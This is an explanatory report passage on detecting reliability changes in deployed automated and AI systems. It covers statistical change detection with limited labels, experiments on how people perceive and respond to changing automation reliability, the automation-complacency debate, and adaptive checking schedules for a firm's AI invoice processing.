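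It is unknown whether any monitor can reach Cao's bound, and those in the experiments did not come close. In a synthetic test, the fastest of 12 monitors that used only labels took 4,692 cases to detect the change at the highest label rate and 20,601 at the lowest. Their extra delay, compared with obtaining every label, was 33 to 39 times 1/b. The monitor that used inputs needed about 1,300 cases at every label rate.

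On the income task, the normal error rate was about 17% and the limit was about 20%. The table shows average delays, in cases, over 500 runs. The last three columns come from a test in which the error rate rose while the inputs stayed the same. A run with no alarm in 200,000 cases counts as a delay of 200,000.

| Normal label rate | Inputs trigger labels, inputs change | Inputs trigger labels, inputs unchanged | Labels alone, inputs unchanged | Both methods, inputs unchanged |
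|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,063 to 2,030 | 136,060 | 4,906 | 9,614 |
| 0.5% | 1,131 to 2,118 | 171,413 | 8,417 | 17,597 |
| 0.2% | 1,245 to 2,230 | 193,622 | 18,957 | 41,934 |

Watching inputs makes detection fast when a harmful change also alters the inputs. On this task and a second one about travel times, the best monitor that used only labels took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to detect the change. It was modelled on DE-CuSum, a version of CUSUM that pauses observations when there is little evidence of a change (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012, *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*).

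Monitoring the inputs rarely detects a change in reliability when the inputs stay the same. At a label rate of 0.2%, it raised no alarm in 458 of the 500 income runs. Combining it with labels raised an alarm in most of those runs, but took about twice as long as using labels alone because the two methods had to share the label budget.

The label rates in the table also understate the work. In Washington, where the model had improved, unusual inputs led the monitor to request more than 99.7% of the labels. A hospital with enough staff to review only 1% of its cases couldn't supply that many. Cao's analysis assumes that the error rate jumps to its new level at once, that cases are independent, and that each label arrives as soon as the monitor requests it. Cao is the sole author and used language models to help develop the proofs, so it would be worth having others check them independently.

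*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to monitor a system's error rate with few true labels. At each step, the researchers have one case with a true label and 15 without, and a second model guesses the answers to all 16. They estimate the error rate from the 15 guessed answers, then correct it by the difference between the true and guessed results on the labelled case. Poor guesses make this estimate noisier but do not bias it, so the method keeps its guarantee against false alarms however bad the second model is. The method needs a true label at every step, from a case typical of what the system is handling at the time.

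In their main language-model test, Zhang and colleagues began giving a small question-answering model harder questions at step 200, and its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, while a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 530. In an image test, the error rate passed the limit at step 600, and the alarms came at about steps 760 and 800, respectively. The extra 15 cases per step cut the delay by 12% in the first test and 20% in the second, which is useful but doesn't remove the need for labels. Better guesses cut the delay further, and with GPT-4.1 as the second model, the average alarm in the language-model test came at step 450.

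A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the image test. Such methods must also assume that the model's guesses are reliable enough, which is hard to verify without labels.

The short delays have two caveats. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to a 25% chance that the monitor would ever give a false alarm. They also compared the limit with the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record dilutes a later rise in errors, as it would in CUSUM without the reset. Suppose a system has an error rate of 1% for 10,000 steps and 4% after that, and the limit is 2%. The average doesn't pass the limit until 5,000 steps after the change, even if the monitor detects every error.

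In other designs, the number of rounds needed to detect a change depends much less on when it comes. On synthetic data, the detector in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) needed only 2.2 to 3.8 more rounds each time the period before the change grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). A tenfold longer period would add five to nine rounds. But this detector responds to any shift in the data, so somebody still has to check outputs to see whether the error rate has risen.

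## How well do people notice that reliability has changed?

A firm can keep a CUSUM total in a spreadsheet, but most people who supervise an automated system rely on their impression of how well it has been working. Psychologists have tested these impressions by asking people to estimate a system's reliability after each answer it gives, or to press a button when they think it has got worse.

### Estimating reliability after every answer

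In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) had students identify ships with an automated aid. Each student saw a dot on a sea chart, used a set of rules to choose one of six vessel classes, and stated her confidence. The aid then recommended a class, which she could accept or reject. After she decided, the screen showed the correct class, and she used a slider to estimate the probability that the aid's next answer would be right.

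This paper covers two experiments. Hutchinson and colleagues report another with the same task in *The Perception of Automation Reliability and Acceptance of Automated Advice*. Nobody warned the students before the aid's reliability changed. The table shows how reliable the aid was for each group.

| Group | Vessels 1–40 | Vessels 41–80 | Vessels 81–120 | Vessels 121–160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High start, then 75% | 90% | 75% | 75% | none |
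| Low start, then 75% | 60% | 75% | 75% | none |
| Constant | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Alternating, high first | 95% | 55% | 95% | 55% |
| Alternating, low first | 55% | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| Large drop | 90% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Medium drop | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Small drop | 90% | 70% | 90% | 90% |

Most of these changes are big enough to detect quickly. With one false alarm per 10,000 checks, a fall in reliability from 95% to 55% takes about 13 answers to detect, according to the formula for detection delay. A fall from 90% to 70% takes about 60, which is longer than that drop lasted.

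The students noticed the changes but adjusted their estimates slowly. In the experiment where the aid's reliability ended at 75% for both groups, students at first rated the aid as less reliable than it was. After the switch, both groups' estimates moved towards 75% without reaching it.

Estimates also dropped right after a wrong answer. That was a mistake in this task, because the researchers had fixed the number of right answers in each block of vessels. When the aid was 90% reliable in the three drop groups, it made exactly one error in every ten vessels, so after that error every remaining answer in the block was sure to be right. The students had no way of knowing this. Lowering the estimate after an error would be sensible with a coding agent whose errors cluster.

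Students who had seen the aid at low reliability gave it lower ratings even after it was working well again.

Students accepted more advice when they thought the aid was more reliable than they were. But in the group that started at 60%, acceptance followed the aid's true reliability more closely than their slider estimates did, so these students may have noticed more than their estimates show.

The slider returned to 50% before each judgement so that students had to give a fresh answer, but this may have pulled their estimates towards the middle. That could explain some of the low ratings for an aid that was right 90% of the time. It can't explain why ratings fell after errors, because the slider started at 50% whether the aid had been right or wrong.

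### A slow estimate and a fast one

Strickland and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, used the judgements of 240 students from these eight groups to compare models of how people learn. The simplest successful model was the delta rule, which moves an estimate part of the way towards each new outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate).

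The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. An outcome loses half its influence after about 23 more answers when α = 0.03, and within two when α = 0.35.

A single delta rule couldn't reproduce both the strong reaction to the latest answer and the slow drift over dozens of answers. The model that fitted best overall has two estimates, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. In this model, a person normally reports the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the gap between them passes a threshold.

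For the alternating group that started with high reliability, the average fitted values were 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 30 percentage points for the threshold. Suppose both estimates are 90%, and the aid then makes two errors followed by a right answer.

| | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the errors | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 90% |
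| After one error | 87% | 59% | 29 points | 87% |
| After a second error | 85% | 38% | 47 points | 38% |
| After a right answer | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 85% |

The reported estimate falls by almost 50 points after the second error and recovers after one right answer. A real person's estimates would look less regular, because they also vary for reasons the model leaves out.

The slow estimate shows why judgements lag. Reliability changes again before the estimate has caught up with the previous change. The average starting estimate in this group was 74%. On average, the slow estimate would climb to about 89% over the first 40 vessels, when the aid was 95% reliable. It would then fall to about 65% by the end of the period at 55%, and recover only to 86% by the end of the next period at 95%.

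Strickland and colleagues scored the models with a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-speed model scored best in seven of the eight groups. In the eighth, where reliability alternated starting from low, it came second to a model in which people recall a single past experience, usually a recent one. That result depended heavily on one student who answered in an unusual way, and without that student the two-speed model scored best in that group too.

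People differed widely, which the group results don't show. For 83% of students, one model was clearly better than the rest. Among these students, the two-speed model was best for 17% to 48%, depending on the group, and the single delta rule for 5% to 22%.

A model that assumes constant reliability best described the behavior of only 0% to 9% of students. It gives every past answer equal weight, so a long good record makes it slower to respond to a decline. Someone who learned this way would still rate the aid at about 75% after 40 answers at 95% reliability and then 40 at 55%.

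Another model works more like change detection. It keeps its estimate steady until the evidence against it is strong enough, then discards the earlier record and starts again. Among the clearly classified students for whom reliability alternated, starting high, it was the best model for 37%, the same share as the two-speed model. An operator who learns this way may seem to ignore several errors and then suddenly change her mind.

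A model with no learning was the best fit for between 4% and 47% of students, depending on the group, according to the paper's table (the text gives 7% as the lowest figure). Some of these students may not have been trying. The 47% comes from the small-drop group, which was told at the start that the aid was 90% reliable. That figure was accurate for 120 of the 160 vessels, so keeping the same estimate throughout wasn't a bad strategy.

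These experiments gave people unusually good conditions for learning. The students had one task, saw the correct answer for every vessel, and had to think about the aid's reliability each time. Strickland and colleagues suggest that busy operators may stop updating their estimates and rely on old ones. They also suggest that experts may change their estimates in steps, since they have less reason to reconsider after every answer.

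The aids also made far more errors than many systems that people leave mostly unchecked. For the firm whose error rate rises from 1% to 4%, a slow learning rate of 0.03 would mean that a single error raised the estimated rate from 1% to 4%, as much as the real change. The fast estimate would jump to 36%, enough to pass the threshold. If people used these learning rates with such a system, they would overreact to isolated errors and have trouble recognising a lasting rise. They may learn more slowly when errors are rare, but these experiments didn't test that.

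### Reporting a decline

Someone who supervises a system may not need to know exactly how reliable it is, only to notice when it gets worse. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people detect such declines in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, using data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches.

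Each participant worked through 12 scenarios. A training phase, usually of 60 screens, showed how reliable the aid was at the start, either 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 screens, its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants checked the aid's individual answers and pressed a "Failure" button when they first thought its overall reliability had fallen.

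Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to the chance that a person had pressed the button by a given point. If L is the loss in percentage points, the chance is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(a + bL))),

where a sets how often people report a decline when there is none, and b sets how sharply reports increase with the loss. The detection threshold is the loss at which P reaches 50%, or −a/b. After 100 screens it was 2.5 points for an aid that started at 75% (95% interval 0.7 to 4.1) and 4.6 points for one that started at 90% (3.5 to 5.6).

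The full curves suggest something different from this result, which at first seems to show that people are less sensitive to a decline when a system starts out more reliable. The next table gives the chance of a report, calculated from the fitted values of a and b.

| Screens seen | Starting reliability | No loss | 5-point loss | 10-point loss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 2% | 5% | 14% | 18.2 points |
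| 20 | 90% | 1% | 3% | 14% | 15.7 points |
| 60 | 75% | 14% | 40% | 73% | 6.4 points |
| 60 | 90% | 4% | 28% | 79% | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% | 4.6 points |

After 100 screens, a typical participant had a 31% chance of falsely reporting a decline when reliability was still 75%, compared with 9% when it was still 90%. When people report declines this readily, even a small loss of reliability will bring the chance of a report to 50%. The threshold therefore depends on both people's ability to detect a loss and their willingness to report one.

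People were better at telling a real loss from no loss when the aid started at 90%. A 5-point loss raised the chance of a report by 47 percentage points when the aid started at 90% and by 37 points when it started at 75%. If people had been willing enough to report a decline from 90% that they also made 31% false reports, with b unchanged, their threshold would have been about 1.5 points, below the 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75%.

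We would expect this from the statistics of error rates. A 5-point loss of reliability raises the error rate from 10% to 15% when the aid starts at 90%, and from 25% to 30% when it starts at 75%. Each of the aid's answers gives about twice as much information about the change in the first case. The original paper, by Tan, Xu and Ma, also fits this reading. In their summary, people took longer to report a decline when the aid started at 90%, but their reports were more accurate.

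The fall in the threshold over time is also hard to interpret. Anyone who has pressed the button counts as having reported a decline at every later point, so the share of people who have reported one can only rise. False reports accumulate along with correct ones, so the threshold would fall even if people became no better at detecting a decline.

The thresholds after 20 screens are the least trustworthy. No aid in the experiment lost more than 10 points, so the values of 18.2 and 15.7 come from extending the curve beyond the data. They show that few people reported anything so early, but not how people would react to a loss of 16 or 18 points.

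The published intervals probably understate the uncertainty. Tan and colleagues got 3,600 observations from 720 scenarios by counting each scenario at five points in time. Their model accounts for differences between people, but not for the close connection between the five observations from one scenario.

People differ greatly in how readily they report a change. In the model, someone whose readiness to report is one standard deviation above average has a 75% chance of wrongly reporting, within 100 screens, that reliability has fallen from 75%. For someone one standard deviation below average, the chance is 6%. A manager who relies on one inspector's sense that reliability has fallen needs to know how often that inspector reports a decline.

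The fitted figures for a typical participant are close to what an inspector would achieve by simply counting errors. Suppose she knows that the aid starts with a 10% error rate, counts its errors over 100 screens and reports a decline if there are at least 15. If errors occur at random, she will falsely report a decline 7% of the time when reliability hasn't changed, and she will detect a 5-point loss 54% of the time and a 10-point loss 92% of the time. The corresponding figures for the typical participant are 9%, 55% and 94%.

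So the participants may have used most of the evidence they had. They look worse by comparison if the researchers fixed the number of errors in each scenario, because then counting the errors would always give the right answer. The comparison also describes a typical participant, and the average over everyone would be somewhat worse because people differ so much. Still, it suggests that 100 answers contain too little evidence for anyone to detect a 5-point loss reliably.

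Noticing a decline is harder in ordinary supervision than in this experiment. The participants knew they were looking for a decline, and the aid had become less reliable in two-thirds of the scenarios. They also checked its answers as they went. A firm that checks one output in 20 must produce 2,000 outputs before its staff have checked 100, and nobody asks them to compare the results with a training phase they have just finished.

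### When automation gets better

Software updates often improve a system, and its supervisors then need to notice that they can check it less. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, compared rising and falling reliability. Online participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, with the colors split 51 to 49. They answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid improved from 50% to 100% reliability for one group and declined from 100% to 50% for the other.

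Every ten images, participants rated how much they agreed that they could trust the aid. Among the 80 people in the analysis, these ratings didn't change detectably in either group.

Participants' use of the aid did change. When their first answer differed from the recommendation, the share of cases in which they switched rose by about 2 percentage points per block as the aid improved and fell by about 3 points per block as it declined. The two trends differed clearly from each other, but neither differed clearly from zero. Over the whole experiment, they amount to changes of about 10 and 15 points, while the aid's reliability changed by 50 points.

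People could produce this pattern without noticing any change in the aid. When the aid is nearly always right, it disagrees with participants mostly on images they have misjudged, and they were probably less sure of those images already. They would then switch to the aid's answer more often because they doubted their own.

The participants had no feedback on whether their answers were right, which may explain why their trust stayed the same. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, therefore ran a similar experiment with another 80 people and showed them the correct answer after every image. Trust still didn't follow reliability, although the researchers had expected it to. People who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout than those who started with the poor one, whose trust didn't increase as the aid improved.

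That lasting difference between the groups is less certain than the reported probability of less than 0.1% suggests. The test used 452 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information the data contain, but the two groups had only 80 people in total. The test seems to have counted repeated ratings by the same person as separate evidence. Holland, Perry and Neyedli found no difference in trust between their groups.

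In the feedback experiment, participants' accuracy followed the aid's reliability, which Holland and Neyedli take as a sign that people kept relying on the aid. But anyone who accepts a constant share of the aid's advice will be more accurate when the advice improves, so accuracy can't show whether people noticed the improvement.

These results seem to conflict with those of Hutchinson and colleagues, whose students did change their estimates. The wording of the question may partly explain the difference. The probability that the next answer will be right has a true value that people can try to match. There is no correct level of agreement with "I can trust the automated system", so one person may rate an aid that is right 80% of the time at 40 on the scale and another may rate it at 90. Trust ratings are therefore weak evidence that people have failed to notice a change.

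The aid's starting reliability may also matter. In an earlier experiment at Neyedli's laboratory, people's trust in an aid fell while its reliability rose from 50% to 100%. In a follow-up, the aid started at 70% and trust rose as it improved. On a question with two possible answers, an aid that is right half the time is no better than guessing, so people in the first experiment may have learned to ignore it before it became useful.

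For both the pump's operator and the firm that checks separate outputs, missing an improvement usually does less harm than missing a decline of the same size. But that comparison counts only checks and missed errors. A supervisor who still distrusts an improved system may also reject its correct answers and replace them with worse ones of her own.

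## Do people check more when reliability varies, and is checking less complacent?

Noticing that a system has become less reliable helps a supervisor only if they then check it more often. The best-known evidence on whether people do so comes from a flight simulation at the Catholic University of America in the early 1990s. Some people worked with automation whose reliability was steady, and others with automation whose reliability changed every ten minutes. Those with the steady automation missed far more of its failures, and researchers still disagree about whether this counts as complacency.

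### Steady and changing automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had already described in more detail an experiment with the same design and 24 adults.

Each person had three tasks in separate windows on one screen. In one window, they used a joystick to keep a moving target in the center. In another, they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. The third window had four engine gauges whose pointers wavered around the middle of their scales. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from the middle, which represented an engine malfunction.

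The software caught most malfunctions, turning on a red light and correcting the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the shifted pointer and press a key before the pointer reset on its own. Reliability here means the share of malfunctions the software caught.

| Group | Reliability | Failures left to the person in ten minutes |
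|---|---|---|
| Constant high | 87.5% | 2 |
| Constant low | 56.25% | 7 |
| Variable | 87.5% and 56.25%, alternating every ten minutes | 2 and 7 in turn |

Everyone worked through four half-hour sessions, divided into 12 ten-minute blocks. For the last two blocks, the researchers switched the automation off, so people had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves.

In the first block, the constant and variable groups caught similar shares of the failures. From the second block on, the variable group did clearly better, and the gap grew. After the fourth block, it caught more than 80% of them, while the constant groups' detection rates stayed low. The 1993 paper reports that the groups began to differ at about 20 minutes. When the automation was turned off, people in the constant groups improved but never caught up with the variable group.

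The difference appeared only when people had other work to do. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable. People could evidently read the gauges, so the constant-reliability groups' trouble was in dividing attention between tasks.

Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, repeated the comparison with 80 people and found a smaller gap. Participants caught 59% of failures when reliability varied and 41% when it stayed at 87.5%. Training with the automation for an hour instead of half an hour made no detectable difference to these rates.

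That experiment can't show whether the variation itself helped, because the variable group also had less reliable automation. Its automation averaged about 72% reliability and failed 27 times over the six blocks, compared with 12 times for the constant group. The 1992 experiment included a constant-low group to separate the two effects, and that group did not differ significantly from the constant-high group. But each of these groups had only six people, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

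### Complacency or sensible adjustment?

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which people form a view of a device when they first use it, and each later encounter that goes the same way strengthens that view. On this account, automation with constant reliability should lead people to decide early that it works well and become complacent, while automation with varying reliability should keep them open-minded.

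They may instead have adjusted sensibly. Someone whose automation performs the same way for an hour learns what to expect and can give more attention to the joystick and the fuel, while automation that gets visibly worse and better gives its user a reason to keep looking. Similarly, in the earlier calculation for a firm that checks its outputs, the best share to check rose with the number of changes.

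The researchers also told people to focus on tracking and fuel, but to catch any malfunction the automation missed. Singh and colleagues went further and told people to pay attention only to those two tasks, while still holding them responsible for failures. Every group received the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the gap between groups, but they do make it harder to call someone negligent for spending little time on the gauges.

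The two explanations make different predictions about the constant-low group. If performance depends on steadiness, these people should do as badly as the constant-high group. If people adjust to what they see, seven failures every ten minutes should keep them looking. The 1992 result supports the steadiness explanation. But when Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson at the University of Toronto repeated the experiment, the constant-high group caught fewer failures than every other group, including the constant-low one, which supports adjustment. Both studies had only six people in each group, so the conflict may be due to chance.

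The number of missed failures doesn't show how often people checked. Suppose a person looks at the gauges every T seconds and always recognises a shifted pointer. Each failure lasts ten seconds, so if T is greater than ten, the person catches a fraction 10/T of them. On these assumptions, Singh and colleagues' participants looked about every 17 seconds when reliability varied and every 24 seconds when it didn't. But a person who looks every ten seconds and recognises only 41% of the shifted pointers would get the same score as one who looks every 24 seconds and recognises them all. The variable-reliability group also pressed the key more often when nothing was wrong, so part of its advantage may have come from a greater readiness to respond.

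Eye tracking can distinguish between these possibilities. If people adjust to what they see, they should look at the gauges more after a failure and less after a long period without one, and the constant-low group should look more than the constant-high group. If constant reliability makes people less attentive, they should look less often over time at either level of reliability, and an occasional failure should do little to reverse the decline. The recordings would also identify people who look directly at a shifted pointer but don't respond.

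### How much looking was enough?

Bagheri and Jamieson recorded eye movements 30 times a second. Moray and Inagaki had argued that only a comparison with an optimum can show complacency, so Bagheri and Jamieson also needed one to judge whether people looked too little. They built it in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*.

The model gives each person one look per second to divide among the three windows. If x, y and z are the looks per second at the gauges, the tracking task and the fuel, then

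x + y + z ≤ 1,

and the total cost is

C = C₁(x) + C₂(y) + C₃(z).

C₁ is the share of automation failures she misses, C₂ is the share of time the target spends outside its area, and C₃ is the share of time the fuel is outside its limits. Each cost is 1 if she never looks at that window and 0 if she looks every second. The curves are nearly flat at both ends, because one more look makes little difference to someone who hardly ever looks or who looks almost constantly. Bagheri and Jamieson gave the three tasks equal weight because they had told participants that the tasks were equally important.

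To fit the curves, the researchers had participants look at a single window in time with a metronome and measured how badly participants did at each pace. The researchers then found the way of dividing looks that had the lowest total cost.

| Reliability | Gauges | Tracking | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | every 4.3 seconds | every 1.5 seconds | every 8.5 seconds |
| 56.25% | every 4.4 seconds | every 1.5 seconds | every 8.5 seconds |

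The two rows are almost identical, although the person has to deal with 3.5 times as many failures in the second. Under the square-root formula, a person should check about 1.9 times as often when the failure rate is 3.5 times as high.

The main reason for the disagreement is that C₁ measures the share of failures missed, not how many. Missing both failures in a reliable block counts as much as missing all seven in an unreliable one, so each missed failure counts as 1/2 in the reliable block and 1/7 in the unreliable one. In the square-root formula, moving to the reliable block lowers the failure rate λ by a factor of 3.5 and raises the damage per failure d by the same factor, so their product and the best interval stay the same.

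Because of the ten-second limit, if a look always reveals a shifted pointer, looking every ten seconds catches every failure, and looking more often adds nothing at any level of reliability. The failure rate then affects only whether those looks are worth making. Sixty looks in ten minutes find two failures with the reliable automation (one per 30 looks) and seven with the unreliable automation (about one per nine looks). If missing a failure is as bad as making 20 looks, a person with the unreliable automation should look every ten seconds, and a person with the reliable automation shouldn't look at all.

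The model can't produce that answer because its only penalty for a look is the attention taken from the other windows. Bagheri and Jamieson recognise the difference in effort, describing the same pace of looking as more "laborious" with reliable automation because more of the looks find nothing.

The right version depends on the job. If the supervisor is there to catch whatever gets through, however rare, the share of failures she misses is a reasonable measure. If each missed failure does the same damage, the number she misses matters instead, and she should check less when failures are rare.

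The constant-high group did worst by the model's measure because its members looked at the gauges significantly less than people in the other groups. On the gauges alone, the variable groups did not differ detectably from the optimum. The constant-high group doesn't seem to have gained anything by looking less, since reliability had no detectable effect on tracking or fuel performance. That counts against the idea that its members had moved their attention to where it was more useful, although with six people per group, the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

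The constant-high group's monitoring cost rose over the first three blocks, then fell, and by the eighth block it was close to that of the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson take this as evidence against complacency, which should grow as people spend longer with reliable automation. The argument works against Langer's mechanism, which doesn't obviously allow people to recover while the automation stays the same. It is weaker against complacency in the sense of checking below a standard, because people who checked too little for most of an hour were below the standard during that time, even if they later recovered. The recovery is also uncertain, because the change in overall cost over time across all four groups was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09).

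The group's detection rate stayed below the others' even after its rate of looking at the gauges had recovered. With six people and two failures each, the group had only 12 chances per block to detect a failure, so one extra miss moves its rate by eight percentage points. If the lag is real, infrequent looking can't fully explain the missed failures. People may have glanced at the gauges but missed failures because they expected to see nothing wrong.

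The optimum is only a rough guide. Bagheri and Jamieson based the tracking curve on five people and the fuel curve on three. The model also assumes that people check at regular intervals and never look away from the screen, although they had to look away to press keys. Three of the four groups fell short of the optimum, with a significantly higher overall cost. Bagheri and Jamieson add that a person checking the gauges at the optimal rate would catch nearly every malfunction without automation, and they doubt that this task needed automating.

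### When people know what to expect

The simulator's screen showed no sign that the automation was about to miss a malfunction. Failures came at random, as they do in most laboratory studies of automation, which makes these studies a poor match for much real work. Real automation often fails for reasons that its users can learn. An air traffic controller can know that conflict warnings are less accurate when the wind forecast is poor, and can check more carefully on those days. In an experiment with random failures, she could not use that skill, and she might look complacent only because she could not predict when the automation would fail.

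In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people how the automation's reliability depended on the context. They compared the results with earlier experiments in which people had received no information about reliability. Under constant high reliability, where detection had been worst, the informed people caught significantly more failures. They seemed to understand the automation better and therefore divide their attention more efficiently.

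This favors the view that people adjust. If steady, reliable automation simply made its users less attentive, a description of when it fails shouldn't have helped so much. But the comparison is between separate experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

In a related 2023 study by Vanessa Bowden and colleagues, participants controlled simulated air traffic with software that found and resolved conflicts between aircraft and failed only once. The instructions led participants to expect higher or lower reliability at different times, and they were more likely to notice the failure if it came when they expected lower reliability. The software had made no earlier mistakes, so this expectation came from the instructions rather than from experience.

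Experiments with a single failure are also closer to ordinary supervision. In the 1992 simulation, even the reliable automation failed every five minutes on average, a rate few companies would accept. In a 1996 study of a single failure, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman found that people who also had other tasks were less likely to notice the failure if it came late in a half-hour session than if it came early.

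A missed failure again fits both explanations. A person who stops looking after 20 perfect minutes may have become careless, or she may have concluded from them that the system rarely fails. The researcher learns only whether each participant noticed the failure, not how her checking changed over time. People often miss a first failure and then do better on later ones, as a sensible observer would after learning that the system can fail.

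### Three standards for the same operator

People in these experiments never knew the automation's exact reliability, and the operator in the earlier pump example doesn't know the pump's. On 1 June, a worn seal raises the pump's failure rate from 0.0025 to 0.01 per hour. She keeps checking every two hours, which is now half as often as she should.

Suppose her employer's written procedure requires a check every two hours until 1 September, and every hour after that. If she keeps a record of faults and accepts one false alarm per 10,000 hours, the formula for detection delay gives about 1,450 hours, or 60 days, before she could notice the change. The table shows how we would judge her under three standards if she never changes her routine.

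| Date | Best rate for the pump's true condition | Best rate given what she could know | Written procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| 10 June | Falls short | Meets it | Meets it |
| 1 August | Falls short | Falls short | Meets it |
| 1 September | Falls short | Falls short | Falls short |

The August entry is an average case, and she could have noticed earlier or later by chance. Ten days after the seal wore out, there is a 31% chance that she has found at most one fault. That would give her no reason to suspect anything, because it happens in 88% of ten-day periods at the old rate.

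Judging the operator by the pump's true condition has the advantage of measuring danger. If the plant's owner wants to know whether the pump was safe in June, it doesn't matter what the operator knew. This standard also reveals arrangements in which everyone behaves reasonably but the system still goes unchecked for too long. Designers should want to find these arrangements, because training can't correct them.

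Judging an operator this way means expecting her to respond to something she couldn't see. The investigator usually can't see it either. Suppose he counts four faults during the 720 hours of June. His best estimate of the failure rate is 0.0056 per hour, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.0015 to 0.014. The best checking interval could therefore be anywhere from 50 minutes to 2.6 hours, a range that includes the operator's two hours. He is also likely to overestimate the rate, because investigations follow accidents and accidents tend to follow unusually bad runs.

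Judging her by the best rate given what she could know avoids this unfairness. She can keep using last month's optimum until she has evidence against it, and is responsible for adjusting once she does. This standard can also be stricter than the true-condition standard. If she hears the pump grinding and keeps checking at her usual rate, she is complacent even if the noise turns out to be harmless.

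It is hard for an investigator to judge what she could have known. In the smartphone-inspection data behind *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection*, hardly anyone had reported a five-point loss in reliability after 20 screens, so it would be unreasonable to expect everyone to notice one that soon. The investigator also has to decide whether to assume she had a written fault record or only her memory. If her employer never gave her a record to keep, the failure may not be her fault.

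Under this standard, what a firm could know must also include what it would have learned from a reasonable amount of checking. If only the evidence in hand counted, a firm that checks none of its outputs could never be complacent. A firm that should check some of its outputs but checks none therefore falls short of the standard from the first day, even before the error rate changes.

The last 20 minutes of the 1992 simulation show how much this standard depends on the details. When the researchers switched the automation off, people who had worked with 87.5% reliability stopped seeing a red light that had come on about every 43 seconds. If the malfunctions came at random, a three-minute gap had only a 1.5% chance of occurring while the automation still worked. These people therefore had good evidence of the shutdown for most of the 20 minutes, and those who kept missing failures look complacent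 by this standard. However, they were busy with two other tasks, and a light that fails to come on is easy to overlook. The green "OK" light also stayed on through every failure, falsely indicating that nothing was wrong.

A written procedure avoids these arguments. The operator knows in advance what her employer expects, an inspector can compare her log with the procedure in a few minutes, and neither of them has to estimate a failure rate. It also protects her from being judged in hindsight, because nobody can tighten the procedure after an accident and apply it to her earlier work. When a missed check could kill someone, a clear rule that people follow may be safer than a better rule that each person has to calculate.

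But a procedure is less useful when the actual failure rate differs from the one its writer assumed. From June to August the operator did everything her employer asked and still checked half as often as the pump required. A person can also follow a procedure while ignoring obvious trouble, such as a grinding pump, and most people would call that complacent. Procedures can also conflict, as when participants in the simulator were instructed to concentrate on tracking and fuel but also to catch every failure that the automation missed. They could hardly do both.

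Using a procedure as the standard therefore moves part of the judgement to whoever must update it. If the pump's owner received the same fault reports as the operator, he also had enough evidence by about the end of July, but he left the two-hour rule in place for another month.

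## What can replace a fixed checking rate?

A checking procedure can adapt to a changing system if it includes a rule for changing the checking rate. The simplest rules need only facts a firm already has, such as the kind of document the system is handling or the date of its last update. More elaborate rules could choose better rates, but their designers need to know how often the system moves between regimes, or how much more likely an error is after another error.

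### One update, step by step

Suppose a firm uses an AI system to read 1,000 invoices and reconcile 100 accounts a day. As before, a check costs 1 and a missed error costs 50, so checking pays when the error rate is above 2%. The system gets 1% of the invoices and 10% of the reconciliations wrong. Its average error rate is about 1.8%, so a firm that used the average would check nothing. A firm that used a separate error rate for each task would check every reconciliation and only a sample of the invoices.

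Suppose the firm installs a new version of the system on a Monday morning. It could then check invoices on a schedule like the one below. The numbers are illustrative, and a different firm would need different ones.

1. The new version number triggers a full check of the first 300 invoices.
2. If reviewers find six errors or fewer, the firm checks a random 20% of invoices until Friday evening. If they find seven or more, it keeps checking everything.
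3. If the week passes without an alarm, the share drops to a random 8%, close to the best share calculated earlier for a system that changes every 100,000 outputs. The firm never goes below this minimum.
4. Reviewers' results feed a CUSUM total throughout. If it signals a change, the firm checks the next 300 invoices in full and applies Monday's test again.

If the new version still gets 1% of invoices wrong, it has about a 3% chance of failing the Monday test. A version that gets 4% wrong has about a 4% chance of passing, and one that gets 3% wrong has a 20% chance of passing.

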